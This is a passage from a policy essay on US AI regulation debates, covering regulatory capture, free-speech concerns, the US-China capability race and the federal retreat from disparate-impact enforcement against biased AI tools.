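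Thierer's best example of a rule that came too early is a 2024 Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which placed duties on both the developers and the users of some AI systems. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, complained in his signing statement that it would "create a complex compliance regime". In 2025 legislators voted to delay the law, and Polis endorsed a federal moratorium on state AI laws. Because the governor who signed the law shared Thierer's worry, that worry is hard to dismiss as industry propaganda.

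Colorado's experience also shows that legislators can correct a badly fitting rule before anyone has to comply with it, although companies still had to pay lawyers to prepare and could not be sure the delay would come. An early law is therefore less permanent than the argument suggests, at least where the legislature meets every year and is willing to listen.

The advocates' main reply is that people can't always use the rights they have. If a landlord rejects a tenant because of a software score, the tenant may never learn that the score was the reason, let alone why it was low. The Fair Housing Act applies to that landlord, but someone has to discover a violation before anyone can act on it. Requirements to test a system or notify applicants are meant to produce the evidence needed to apply existing law. Enforcement also depends on who runs the agencies. Thierer relied on a statement by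 Biden's agency heads, and their successors are free to take fewer cases.

The gap is wider for catastrophic risk. Suppose a company's model helps someone release a pathogen. A court could order the company to pay damages, but no company has enough money to compensate the victims of a pandemic, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it less than the harm would justify. Assigning blame after an injury works well for small, frequent accidents, but much less well for harms that nobody can undo.

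In 2024, when Cruz was the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, he called such dangers "all theoretical" and said that nobody had ever seen such damage from AI, according to the committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*. That was a fair description of the record in 2024, but it is weak evidence about the future, because the models change every few months and new ones can do things that past ones could not. By 2026 the administration itself took one such danger seriously enough to restrict models with strong cyber abilities.

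Cruz's own legislation also shows that existing law had gaps. He co-wrote the Take It Down Act with the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar, and he calls it the only modern federal law regulating AI. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*, he said that fake intimate images had increased by more than 3,000% in a year and that women and teenage girls made up over 95% of the victims. Cruz can consistently reply that legislators should wait until a harm appears and they understand it, then write a narrow rule. But under that approach, many people suffer the harm before the rule is written.

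Cruz's other proposal, the SANDBOX Act, fits less easily with the claim that existing law suffices. The bill, which he introduced in September 2025, would let a company ask for a two-year waiver of, or change to, a federal regulation that obstructs its use of AI. The company would have to sign an agreement to reduce risks to health and consumers. Cruz says that the bill is no "free pass" and that contract, negligence and consumer-protection law would still apply. But the regulations a company could ask to have waived are part of the existing law that is supposed to protect the public. The remaining protection would depend on how readily agencies granted waivers.

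Thierer does not claim that existing law covers everything. In his September testimony, he said that NIST and its testing institute, CAISI, should oversee the safety and security of frontier models, and that Congress could give them more authority and money. He was also open to federal transparency requirements and new liability rules if they passed a strict cost-benefit test. Thierer, who has argued longest for permissionless innovation, would therefore accept more federal oversight of advanced models than existed in December 2026. The existing-law argument is strongest against new rules that repeat an existing prohibition and add paperwork, but it gives little reason to oppose rules that reveal violations or address harms too large for a court to repair.

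### Large companies want the rules

Regulatory capture occurs when rules end up serving the firms they govern. In Paris, Vance said the companies demanding AI regulation most aggressively were very often those that already had an advantage. When a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, he said, officials should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent.

Cruz claimed in 2024 that rich AI entrepreneurs exaggerate the danger of their own products and ask the government to save everyone from them. He said they place former employees in Congress and the executive branch to write the rules, then applaud the new bureaucracy, which protects them from competitors.

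The economic reasoning behind this is sound. Many compliance costs are fixed, so they do not shrink with the size of the company. If a rule requires two specialists who together cost $400,000 a year, the expense is negligible for a company that spends billions but takes a tenth of a startup's $4 million budget. Thierer quotes a remark that "paperwork favors the powerful", and this applies to AI as well.

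In October 2025 Sacks wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Sacks was responding to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the accusation, and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended the company, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

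Nobody outside Anthropic can determine its motives, and they matter less for judging a rule than Sacks implies. A company may sincerely fear its own product and also notice that a rule would hurt its rivals. Legislators can, however, check whom the rule would burden.

Biden's reporting duty would have burdened only a few well-resourced companies, and startups below the threshold would have paid nothing. The government expected the whole industry to spend 5,000 hours a year on paperwork, which would have cost $1 million at $200 an hour. America's four largest AI companies planned to spend about 700,000 times as much on infrastructure in 2026. The true burden may have been several times higher than the estimate, which came from the agency that proposed the rule and left out the cost of running tests. Even a cost a hundred times higher would not have determined which companies survived.

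Supporters of the opportunity-first case offer less evidence on costs than one would expect. In his two statements, Thierer cites estimates by Will Rinehart, who has also written on AI law for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, but he gives none of the figures. On the burden for small companies, he cites Engine, which lobbies for startups, and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm that invests in AI companies. Both know the subject but have a stake in the answer. The same is true of the incumbents Vance warned about, so it would be odd to distrust a large company's case for rules while accepting an investor's case against them.

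The companies' behaviour only partly fits the capture argument, which holds that rules protect the largest companies. In 2023 Altman called for AI regulation before the Senate. By the May 2025 hearing, Tech Policy Press observed, he and other executives were instead pressing for investment in infrastructure and skills. If rules reliably protected the largest companies, those companies would probably have kept asking for them. Cruz told the hearing that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported Biden's approach, but his capture argument depends on their having supported it for their own advantage.

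Regulatory capture can also lead to less regulation. Kraus describes how Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then argued for lighter European rules, warning that the AI Act "could kill Mistral". In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules for general-purpose models. O may have been right about the Act, but the example shows that the ties between industry and government that Cruz complained of do not always lead to more regulation.

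The risk of regulatory capture is a good argument for exempting small companies through thresholds, disclosing who asked for a rule, and being suspicious of any licence that lets existing firms judge new ones. It is also a reason not to decide on models one at a time in private, because a company with friends in the White House can influence such a decision more easily than a published standard.

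### Safety becomes a cover for policing speech

The remaining argument is that safety measures can be used to restrict speech and promote political views, and it explains much of the hostility to the word "safety". In Paris Vance criticised the European Union's Digital Services Act, which makes large platforms deal with illegal content and with risks such as disinformation. He said that protecting a child from a predator online is different from stopping an adult from reading an opinion that the government considers misinformation. He also recalled that image generators had depicted George Washington as black, and took this as proof that companies and activists were using AI to push a social agenda.

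Republicans cite CISA, the cybersecurity agency, as a precedent. Congress created CISA with bipartisan support to protect national security, but in one document the Senate Commerce Committee alleges that the Biden administration turned it into an "unaccountable censorship agency" that focused on social media. The committee warned that new AI agencies could develop in the same way. Democrats reject that account, but the concern about new agencies does not depend on it. An agency with power over a company can informally ask it to change its product's output, and the company may comply without any court reviewing the request. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, counts this practice, which lawyers call jawboning, as a form of government censorship of AI.

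The argument defeats a safety rule only if the rule gives officials influence over opinions. Rules against misinformation clearly do, but a test of whether a model can break into a power company's network does not, nor does a duty to check whether a tenant-screening score works equally well for black and white applicants. Cruz nevertheless told the May 2025 hearing that proposals to test AI for discrimination and issue guidance documents were "something out of Orwell". His objection conflates what a chatbot says about race with whether a landlord's software rejects people because of their race.

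Some of the worry about existing policy was also misplaced. The AI Action Plan told NIST to remove certain terms from its risk framework, but Thierer's colleagues at the R Street Institute pointed out that two of them, "misinformation" and "climate change", do not appear in the framework.

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It allows agencies to buy a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, only if it is "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The Brennan Center's *How Trump's AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025) argued that the order would promote censorship by making companies conform to the administration's ideology. R Street, which supports most of Trump's AI policy, also raised concerns, writing that the order left "bias" undefined, that each new administration could reinterpret it, and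 that the order contradicted the administration's view that government should stay out of private platforms' decisions about speech.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, took a more favorable view of the order in *Evaluating the "Woke AI" Executive Order* (2025). He argued that it is probably constitutional because the government may choose what it buys. A company would have a case if it could not afford to maintain separate models for the government and the public, because the order would then in practice control what the public gets too. Rozenshtein thought this objection weak, since companies can adjust one underlying model for different customers and the order lets them comply by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions that shape a model's answers. He warned that the outcome depends on whether officials follow the text or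 use it to punish companies they consider left-wing.

That warning applies equally to a safety agency under a Democratic president, and it is the most useful part of the free-speech argument. Some advocates of testing share it. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, a 2026 column by a journalist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, welcomed the administration's new interest in reviewing models before release. It also reported critics' fears that officials would block models they considered "woke" or demand favours from the companies.

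Congress can guard against this without giving up testing. It could limit a testing agency to named dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and forbid officials to press companies over political content. The White House asked for something close to the second measure in its March 2026 legislative framework. According to *Rep. Hageman Introduces Bill to Hold Federal Employees Accountable for AI Censorship*, from Rep. Harriet Hageman's office, the White House called on Congress to stop the federal government from coercing AI providers into altering content for partisan reasons, and to give Americans a way to seek redress. Such a law would protect speech from both parties while letting an agency test whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

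## Would safety rules cost the United States its lead over China?

Officials also object to safety rules because they fear that China would overtake the United States. Their argument has four steps:

1. The country that leads in AI will gain economic and military power over the others.
2. Safety rules slow down the companies that have to follow them.
3. China will not slow down its own companies.
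4. American rules would therefore give China the lead and make Americans less safe.

The White House wrote in its AI Action Plan that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would "set global AI standards and reap broad economic and military benefits". In September 2026, President Trump rejected a call from company leaders to slow down, saying "Whoever wins AI, wins," according to Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026). He added that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep that lead. Trump accepted that AI needs some regulation but gave no specifics, according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

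The argument that safety rules would end the US lead over China is a serious objection to rules that would delay American models by many months or permanently slow research. It is a weak objection to requirements to test models and report the results, which take little time. It is also partly wrong about China, which already regulates AI.

The claim that AI leadership will decide national power is a forecast, so nobody can test it directly yet. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, calls AI a contest that will shape the balance of power for decades. The forecast is plausible for cyberattacks, which the best models can already carry out against weakly defended networks. It is less clear for the economy, where a country gains from using AI as well as building it. Caixin Global (2026), reporting on Stanford University's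 AI Index, noted that the United States led in notable models, by 50 to 30, and in private investment, while China led in robots and in the most influential research papers. A country with the second-best model could gain more than its rival if its factories adopted AI faster.

### How large is the lead?

Estimates of the lead differ partly because some researchers measure it in months and others in test scores. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, finds that every frontier model since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

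In May 2026, government testers at CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model they had tested, and estimated a similar lag of about eight months (CAISI 2026). DeepSeek's own estimate was three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR).

The choice of tests explains much of this disagreement. On a public set of hard science questions, DeepSeek V4 scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a programming test that CAISI had kept private, they scored 44% and 78%. Developers can tune a model to public tests, and the questions can leak into its training data, so the private test is probably the better guide. CAISI has a mandate to promote American AI, which is a reason for some caution, but it committed to its set of tests before seeing the results.

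Comparisons of scores show a smaller gap, which seems to be closing. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm, put it at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October the state-run China Daily reported a gap of about 3%, which it called the lowest on record, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). But Stanford had already published a figure of 2.7% in April, so these percentages don't measure the same thing.

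A small gap in scores can also reflect a large difference in ability, because scores bunch together near the top of an easy test. CAISI's ratings imply that GPT-5.5 would solve more than nine in ten tasks that DeepSeek V4 had an even chance of solving. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 impressed Bloomberg's analysts by topping a programming ranking, but CAISI tested it across several fields and found it about as capable as an OpenAI model from December 2025.

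The gap between American and Chinese models is wider in cyberattacks than in overall scores. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American testers told models to break into a simulated company network, which took 32 steps. On average, Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. Another 41 tasks involved known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser. The best American models ran code of their choice on the target in 20 of these tasks on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none.

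Together, these results suggest that the United States led by somewhat more than half a year in late 2026, though the lead could well be larger or smaller. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in November that China's lag might reach nine months. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) compares three leading American companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones, so China's chances do not depend on any single developer.

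### Chips, copying and regulation

Computing power is probably the largest cause of the US lead, though nobody has measured how much each cause contributes. A United Nations scientific panel found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). American export controls keep the most advanced chips from Chinese companies, which responded by building dozens of open-source models on "good enough" technology (DW, 2026).

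The United States can restrict chip exports to protect its lead over China and still impose safety rules at home, such as requiring American companies to test their models.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, helps China catch up because it costs far less than discovering the same abilities independently. The Decoder suggested that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse at cyberattacks than the American models. Ahmed lists export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese developers.

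Advances also spread through open-weight models. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months since January 2026. If American companies moved faster by skipping safeguards, their Chinese rivals would therefore get some of the benefit within months. A slowdown by American companies would probably also slow the companies that learn from them somewhat.

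It is hard to see an effect of regulation in these figures. American models have led both under Biden's reporting requirement and since Trump revoked it. But that requirement was light, so the comparison can't show how a strict licensing system would affect their lead.

The effect of safety rules on the American lead depends on whether they delay releases or slow development, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a law made every American developer wait 30 days for government tests before releasing a model. The American lead in public releases would fall from about seven months to six and stay there, because companies could work on their next models during the wait. Suppose instead that rules permanently slowed American progress by 20%. The United States would lose 2.4 months of its lead every year, and China would catch up in about three years at its current pace.

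The administration has itself asked for something close to the 30-day wait. Under Trump's June 2026 order, developers can volunteer to give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release. A mandatory version might delay releases longer, especially if the testers had too few staff to finish on time, but the delay would have to be very long to eliminate the American lead.

### Abiri's case against racing

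Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, gives the fullest answer to the race argument in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He opposes what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the policy of winning first and writing the rules later. Its supporters believe that every extra month of speed adds more to national security than oversight could add by reducing risk. Abiri argues that this makes sense only if the lead will last, rules cause serious delay, and arriving first adds more security than a hurried release takes away.

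He denies that the lead will last. On one popular ranking, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. He also cites DeepSeek, which reported spending about $6 million to train a model that matched one of OpenAI's, though its full costs were probably much higher.

Abiri overstates the point here. Chinese companies do match each American model within months, but by then an American company has usually released a better one. The United States has kept its lead this way since 2023, and a country can benefit from a lead it has to keep renewing.

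Abiri's evidence on delay comes mostly from other industries. When Britain's financial regulator let firms try out new products under supervision, it approved them 40% faster than usual. In the United States, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. These examples show that regulators can become faster, but not that companies would move more slowly without them. A 9.9-month review would use up the entire American lead in AI. Abiri admits that badly designed rules can be expensive, citing American banking rules that added over $50 billion a year to banks' costs.

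He then asks whether racing makes a country safer over three periods taken from Dario Amodei's July 2023 Senate testimony.

| Period | Main danger | Safeguards that Abiri says a race would weaken |
|---|---|---|
| About one year | Disinformation and cyberattacks | Labels showing where content came from, disclosure by platforms, legal liability |
| One to three years | Biological weapons | Screening of DNA orders, tests of models, export controls |
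| More than three years | Loss of control over AI that matches or exceeds human abilities | Tests before release, gradual release, limits agreed between countries |

Abiri argues that in the near term, AI makes falsehoods easy to produce while checking them remains difficult. In May 2023, a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly pushed down share prices. The argument about the race with China hardly applies to the safeguards he proposes here, because labeling a video does not slow down research.

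On biological weapons, he says AI could give small groups knowledge that only a few state laboratories once had. If countries compete by loosening their standards, companies have less reason to look for such dangers before release, and governments have fewer ways to learn of them.

Abiri considers the race argument strongest in the long term. Its supporters say democracies must be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, so that authoritarian governments cannot shape it to their values. He replies that being first would not keep the technology in democratic hands, because rivals could steal the model or copy and modify it. He adds that each country's rush gives the others a reason to hurry, until all have given up safeguards they would have preferred to keep. His title adapts "mutually assured destruction", the Cold War doctrine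 that nuclear war would destroy both sides.

#### The best answer to Abiri

Supporters of racing can use Abiri's evidence about copying against him. If dangerous abilities spread within months, American rules will restrain only American companies, and a criminal can switch to a Chinese model with weak safeguards, such as Kimi K3. Americans would then bear the full burden of their rules and get only a few months of protection.

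They can add that a lead of a few months is useful. A company with the best model can use it to find flaws in widely used software, so engineers can fix them before attackers have an equally good model. The lead may also start to grow. CFR points out that American companies now use AI to speed up work on their next models. Abiri's figures on the gap end in early 2025, so they would not show any growth since then.

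This argument supports staying ahead, but it is a poor reason to drop safeguards. The extra months help defenders only if someone tests the model's hacking ability, warns the makers of vulnerable software and keeps attackers from using the model in the meantime. Some rules also work no matter who built the model. For example, a DNA supplier that screens orders can refuse a dangerous sequence whether the customer used an American or a Chinese model.

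Abiri's "Regulation Sacrifice" describes the administration's speeches better than its decisions. In June 2026 the administration restricted the two Anthropic models because officials feared that users could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards. If those officials had valued every month of speed above any reduction in risk, they would have left the models on sale.

### What China regulates

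China already had stricter AI rules than those in Biden's order when David Sacks criticized the order in January 2025. Sacks wrote that it had "hamstrung" American companies without asking whether China would do the same, and added, "Obviously not." Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to file details of their algorithms, pass security assessments and follow "core socialist values". China also requires labels on some AI-generated media.

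Abiri reports that the Chinese company Baidu had to hold back its chatbot, Ernie Bot, for about six months while regulators assessed it. This weakens his claim that rules need not slow companies down, since six months is nearly America's entire lead over China. Later approvals went faster. Eleven companies had permission by early September 2023, less than a month after China's rules took effect, and 346 services had registered by March 2025.

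American safety advocates would not want to copy much of this system, which exists largely to control political speech. The Chinese government also wants AI to develop quickly. It dropped a plan to license every service in advance, and the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that its lenient approach may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage.

The record on catastrophic risk is mixed. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping warned Communist Party leaders of "unprecedented risks and challenges" from AI, while urging them to master advanced chips. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with Xi's position. According to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*, Chinese institutions overtook American ones in 2025 in the number of accepted papers on responsible AI, a field that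 includes bias and the alignment of AI with human intentions. In 2024, American institutions led by 788 papers to 322.

However, speeches and papers do not prevent the release of a dangerous model. Experts at a July 2026 discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues said that Chinese AI law now refers to misuse, malfunction and systemic risk, but they disagreed about whether Chinese officials would take catastrophic risk seriously before they saw evidence of AGI. Chinese regulation did not prevent Moonshot from offering Kimi K3 with weak safeguards.

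China does regulate AI, contrary to the claim that it won't, but it might still refuse to delay a powerful model that could be dangerous in the wrong hands. Its experience also shows that a country can check AI services before release and remain a close competitor, though China might have been closer without the checks.

### Why Washington rejects international rules

Safety advocates often answer the race argument by proposing common rules. If American and Chinese companies had to meet the same standard, neither country would fall behind by being careful. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that AI "does not stop at borders" and that no country could understand its effects alone, according to Common Dreams (2026).

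US officials have mostly refused to join international efforts to govern AI. At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a non-binding statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not. In New Delhi a year later, Michael Kratsios said, "we totally reject global governance of AI". He argued that AI could not bring a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralized control".

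The administration prefers coalitions that it leads. Its Pax Silica initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals had 24 signatories by summer 2026, and 34 countries joined the United States in a statement favouring growth. When all 193 UN members met in Geneva that July to discuss AI, the United States took part only at working level.

Guterres opened the Geneva meeting by calling for a global system to govern AI, according to Tanner and colleagues. Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, spoke there about adoption, economic growth and liberty. Experts at the July discussion doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve much in September unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems, such as incidents involving open-weight models.

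American officials reasonably object that authoritarian governments might sign strict international limits and then cheat. Inspectors can count missiles, but AI development takes place inside commercial data centres, and a thief can copy a finished model. China has also opposed any framework that might contain its progress. Earlier agreements achieved little. Abiri notes that the only firm commitment in the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which both countries signed, was to meet again. China's own proposal, a World AI Cooperation Organization, has 29 signatories, but several experts at the July discussion thought it was mostly for show.

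The US government is right that nobody has offered a treaty that would reliably bind China. That is a good reason to reject strict limits on American companies in exchange for Chinese promises, but a much weaker reason to refuse a narrow arrangement, such as one in which the two countries warn each other when criminals misuse an open-weight model. Joining would slow the United States very little, and it could leave if China did not share information.

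Acting alone has also hurt the United States in the race. After the June restrictions on Anthropic's models, many Pax Silica members wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American AI, according to Tanner and colleagues. Some companies were already turning to Chinese models where American ones were harder to get or too expensive. If the largest ecosystem wins, as the White House wrote in the Action Plan, restrictions that foreign customers can't predict may help China more than a published safety test would.

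## Does algorithmic bias still need federal attention?

Officials believe the main legal test for unintended discrimination is itself unfair, and they have largely stopped applying it since April 2025. This objection is separate from the race with China, which gives them little reason to neglect biased software because checking whether a hiring tool treats women fairly does not slow research on advanced models.

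Algorithmic bias still needs federal attention, but for a narrower reason than civil-rights groups often give. Recent studies show that some widely used systems respond to a person's race, sex or income, sometimes in unexpected directions, though they do not show that software generally treats people worse than human managers do. A rejected applicant cannot see this bias, because the pattern appears only when someone compares the results of hundreds of people. Federal agencies can demand that comparison, but several have announced that they will stop bringing cases based on it.

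### How disparate impact works

Most of the dispute concerns disparate impact, the doctrine under which a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful even without intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court adopted it for employment in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. The company required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test for employment. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither had much to do with job performance. The Court ruled against the company even though lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. In 1991, Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the main federal statute on job discrimination.

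Suppose a delivery company uses software to screen job applicants, 200 men and 200 women. The software passes 100 of the men (50%) and 60 of the women (30%), so the women's pass rate is 0.6 times the men's. Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. The software would have had to pass 80 women to reach 0.8.

Chance is an unlikely explanation for this gap. If the software treated men and women alike, a gap this large would occur about once in 20,000 tries. But the ratio means little without the number of applicants. If only 20 men and 20 women had applied, and ten men and six women had passed, the ratio would still be 0.6, but chance would produce such a gap about one time in five.

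Even a gap that chance cannot explain does not prove unlawful discrimination. The job may require a commercial driving licence that fewer of the women hold. An opinion from the Justice Department, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), sets out the three steps of a lawsuit, which in this example might go as follows:

1. The women must show that a particular practice causes the gap. They might find that the software deducts points for breaks in employment, and that more women than men have taken breaks to raise children.
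2. The company must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. It might produce records in which drivers with long breaks had more accidents.
3. If the company succeeds, the women can still win by showing that it refused an equally effective alternative. Suppose that ignoring breaks would have raised the number of women who passed from 60 to 85, and that the new drivers would have been just as safe.

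A ratio above 0.8 does not prove that the software is fair, either. The software could pass men and women at the same rate but choose the wrong women, or it could reject one woman because of her sex, which is illegal regardless of the overall rates.

The disparate-impact doctrine matters more for software than for human managers because software has no motives for a court to examine, and the people who built it may not have intended to discriminate. Deleting race or sex from the data doesn't prevent bias, because other facts, such as a break in employment, carry some of the same information. Civil-rights groups therefore regard disparate impact as their main legal tool against biased AI, which is the subject of the Leadership Conference's *When Machines Discriminate* (2026).

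### What the government has changed

In the administration's early days, agencies took down two guidance documents on how existing law applied to software, according to the Leadership Conference's *Trump's Executive Order*. One came from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, and told employers how to check hiring algorithms for disparate impact. The other was the housing department's advice on tenant screening. Removing them didn't change anyone's legal duties, but a landlord who wanted to follow the law now had less help working out what it required.

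On 23 April 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), which made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". He told every agency to give disparate-impact cases low priority, review its pending ones within 45 days, and review old court settlements within 90 days.

Agencies went on to act in most of the areas where people worry about biased software:

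- **Employment.** The EEOC dropped its pending disparate-impact cases within about a month and stopped funding state agencies for similar ones, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*.
- **Federally funded programmes.** In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. It did so without first asking for public comment. The Education Department rescinded its own rule in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).
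- **Lending.** In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to remove the doctrine from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.
- **Consumer protection.** The Federal Trade Commission gave up such cases in August 2026. It argued that they exceed its authority and push companies to take race into account, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

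In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel went further and told the EEOC that the agency's long-standing interpretation of Title VII was unconstitutional. It said an employer need only show that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. The delivery company could then defend its penalty for career breaks by saying it wanted reliable drivers, even if it had no records linking breaks to accidents. Epstein Becker Green points out that the opinion binds the EEOC but that no court has adopted it.

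The EEOC has since given up many of its tools for finding disparities. In December 2026 it approved a final rule rescinding its 1978 guidelines on selection procedures and adverse impact, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). Those guidelines contain the four-fifths rule and explain how an employer can show that a test predicts performance. Other agencies also adopted them, and the EEOC has said its decision does not affect how those agencies apply them, according to the National Law Review.

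On 8 December the commission also voted to end a 60-year-old requirement for tens of thousands of companies to report the make-up of their workforces, according to Associated Press' *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026). The reports do not include hiring tools' pass rates, so they could never prove that software was biased, but investigators could use them to decide which companies to investigate further.

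Officials can argue that the EEOC lacks the resources to investigate everything, and its June 2026 enforcement plan describes intentional discrimination as inherently "more egregious". Most people would agree that an employer who refuses to hire Black workers behaves worse than one who buys a bad test. But the EEOC could have given intentional cases priority and still kept its guidelines and reports. Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democratic president, objected that the plan came just as employers were using more AI tools with "inherent biases".

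#### Fairness disappears from the documents

The administration also removed fairness from documents on AI research. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that NIST had sent new research agreements to the outside members of the AI Safety Institute's consortium, dropping all mention of "AI fairness", "AI safety" and "responsible AI" and asking members to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". Researchers could still study unfair lending software, but the government no longer listed fairness among the work it wanted from them.

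The AI Action Plan instructs NIST to cut "diversity" and other terms from its risk framework. This probably matters less than the loss of enforcement, since a company can test its software for bias without using the word "diversity". But the change makes such testing look like a political choice, which may discourage firms that hope to sell to the government from doing it.

The "woke AI" order replaced one idea of bias with another. It bars suppliers from deliberately building ideologies into the models they sell to agencies, and its leading example is diversity, equity and inclusion. If a supplier breaks this rule and doesn't fix the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the supplier for removing the model. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write the requirement into their contracts. It also asked them to collect basic documents about each model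 and give users a way to report answers that break the rules.

The Leadership Conference argues that these rules may make discriminatory design a condition of winning a contract, since developers could become afraid to correct known biases. That could happen if officials treat every correction as ideology, but the order does not require a model to rate Black applicants lower than equally qualified white ones. The larger problem is that the order does not require agencies to check whether a model that answers political questions neutrally gives men and women different scores for the same work.

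### What recent studies found

The best recent experiments change only a person's identity, so if the software's answer changes, identity must have caused it. This avoids the main weakness of a raw comparison such as the delivery company's, in which the men and women may have had different qualifications.

*Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to hiring. The researchers asked five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs, with randomly assigned names to signal race and sex. The models scored women higher than men with similar education, experience and skills, and scored Black men lower. The researchers estimated that these differences would change otherwise similar candidates' chances of being hired by one to three percentage points.

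People who expect AI to reproduce old prejudices would not have predicted the advantage for women, and people who think bias is a solved or invented problem have to explain the penalty for Black men. A comparison by race alone could have hidden that penalty, because higher scores for Black women would have offset some of it.

The effect is small by the standards of disparate-impact law. If a model passes 50% of one group and 47% of another, the ratio of the pass rates is 0.94, well above the warning level. But a small difference in scores matters most for the jobs that are hardest to get. If an employer accepts only the top tenth of applicants, the same three-point gap could mean pass rates of 10% and 7%, a ratio of 0.7.

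Evidence from medicine shows larger effects. In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 1,000 emergency-department cases, half real and half invented. They wrote 32 versions of each case, changing the description of the patient but not the symptoms, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. The models recommended mental-health assessments for some groups of gay, lesbian and transgender patients about six to seven times as often as doctors thought necessary. They also suggested advanced scans, such as CT and MRI, more often for patients described as rich.

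Unexpectedly, the models were more likely to recommend urgent care or invasive treatment for patients described as Black or homeless. Extra treatment can still hurt people, since unnecessary procedures carry risks and cost money. However, no patient received care based on these answers, and a doctor might have overruled many of them.

A third experiment gives some reason to doubt that people will catch such errors. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose candidates for 16 jobs with the help of a simulated AI. With neutral AI advice or none, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, they followed it up to 90% of the time. The participants were not professional recruiters with reputations at stake, so real managers may be more sceptical. Still, both Biden's and Trump's rules for federal agencies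 rely on human review as a safeguard, and this experiment suggests that a reviewer may simply approve what the software recommends.

This evidence doesn't show how biased the tools in use in late 2026 are. The hiring study tested models from 2024, which developers have since replaced several times, and companies often buy specialised screening software instead of asking a chatbot to score résumés. Developers may have reduced these biases or introduced new ones. The age of the evidence is a reason to avoid confident claims in either direction and to keep testing, because finding no bias in one version is only weak evidence that the next will have none.

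### The civil-rights case for federal action

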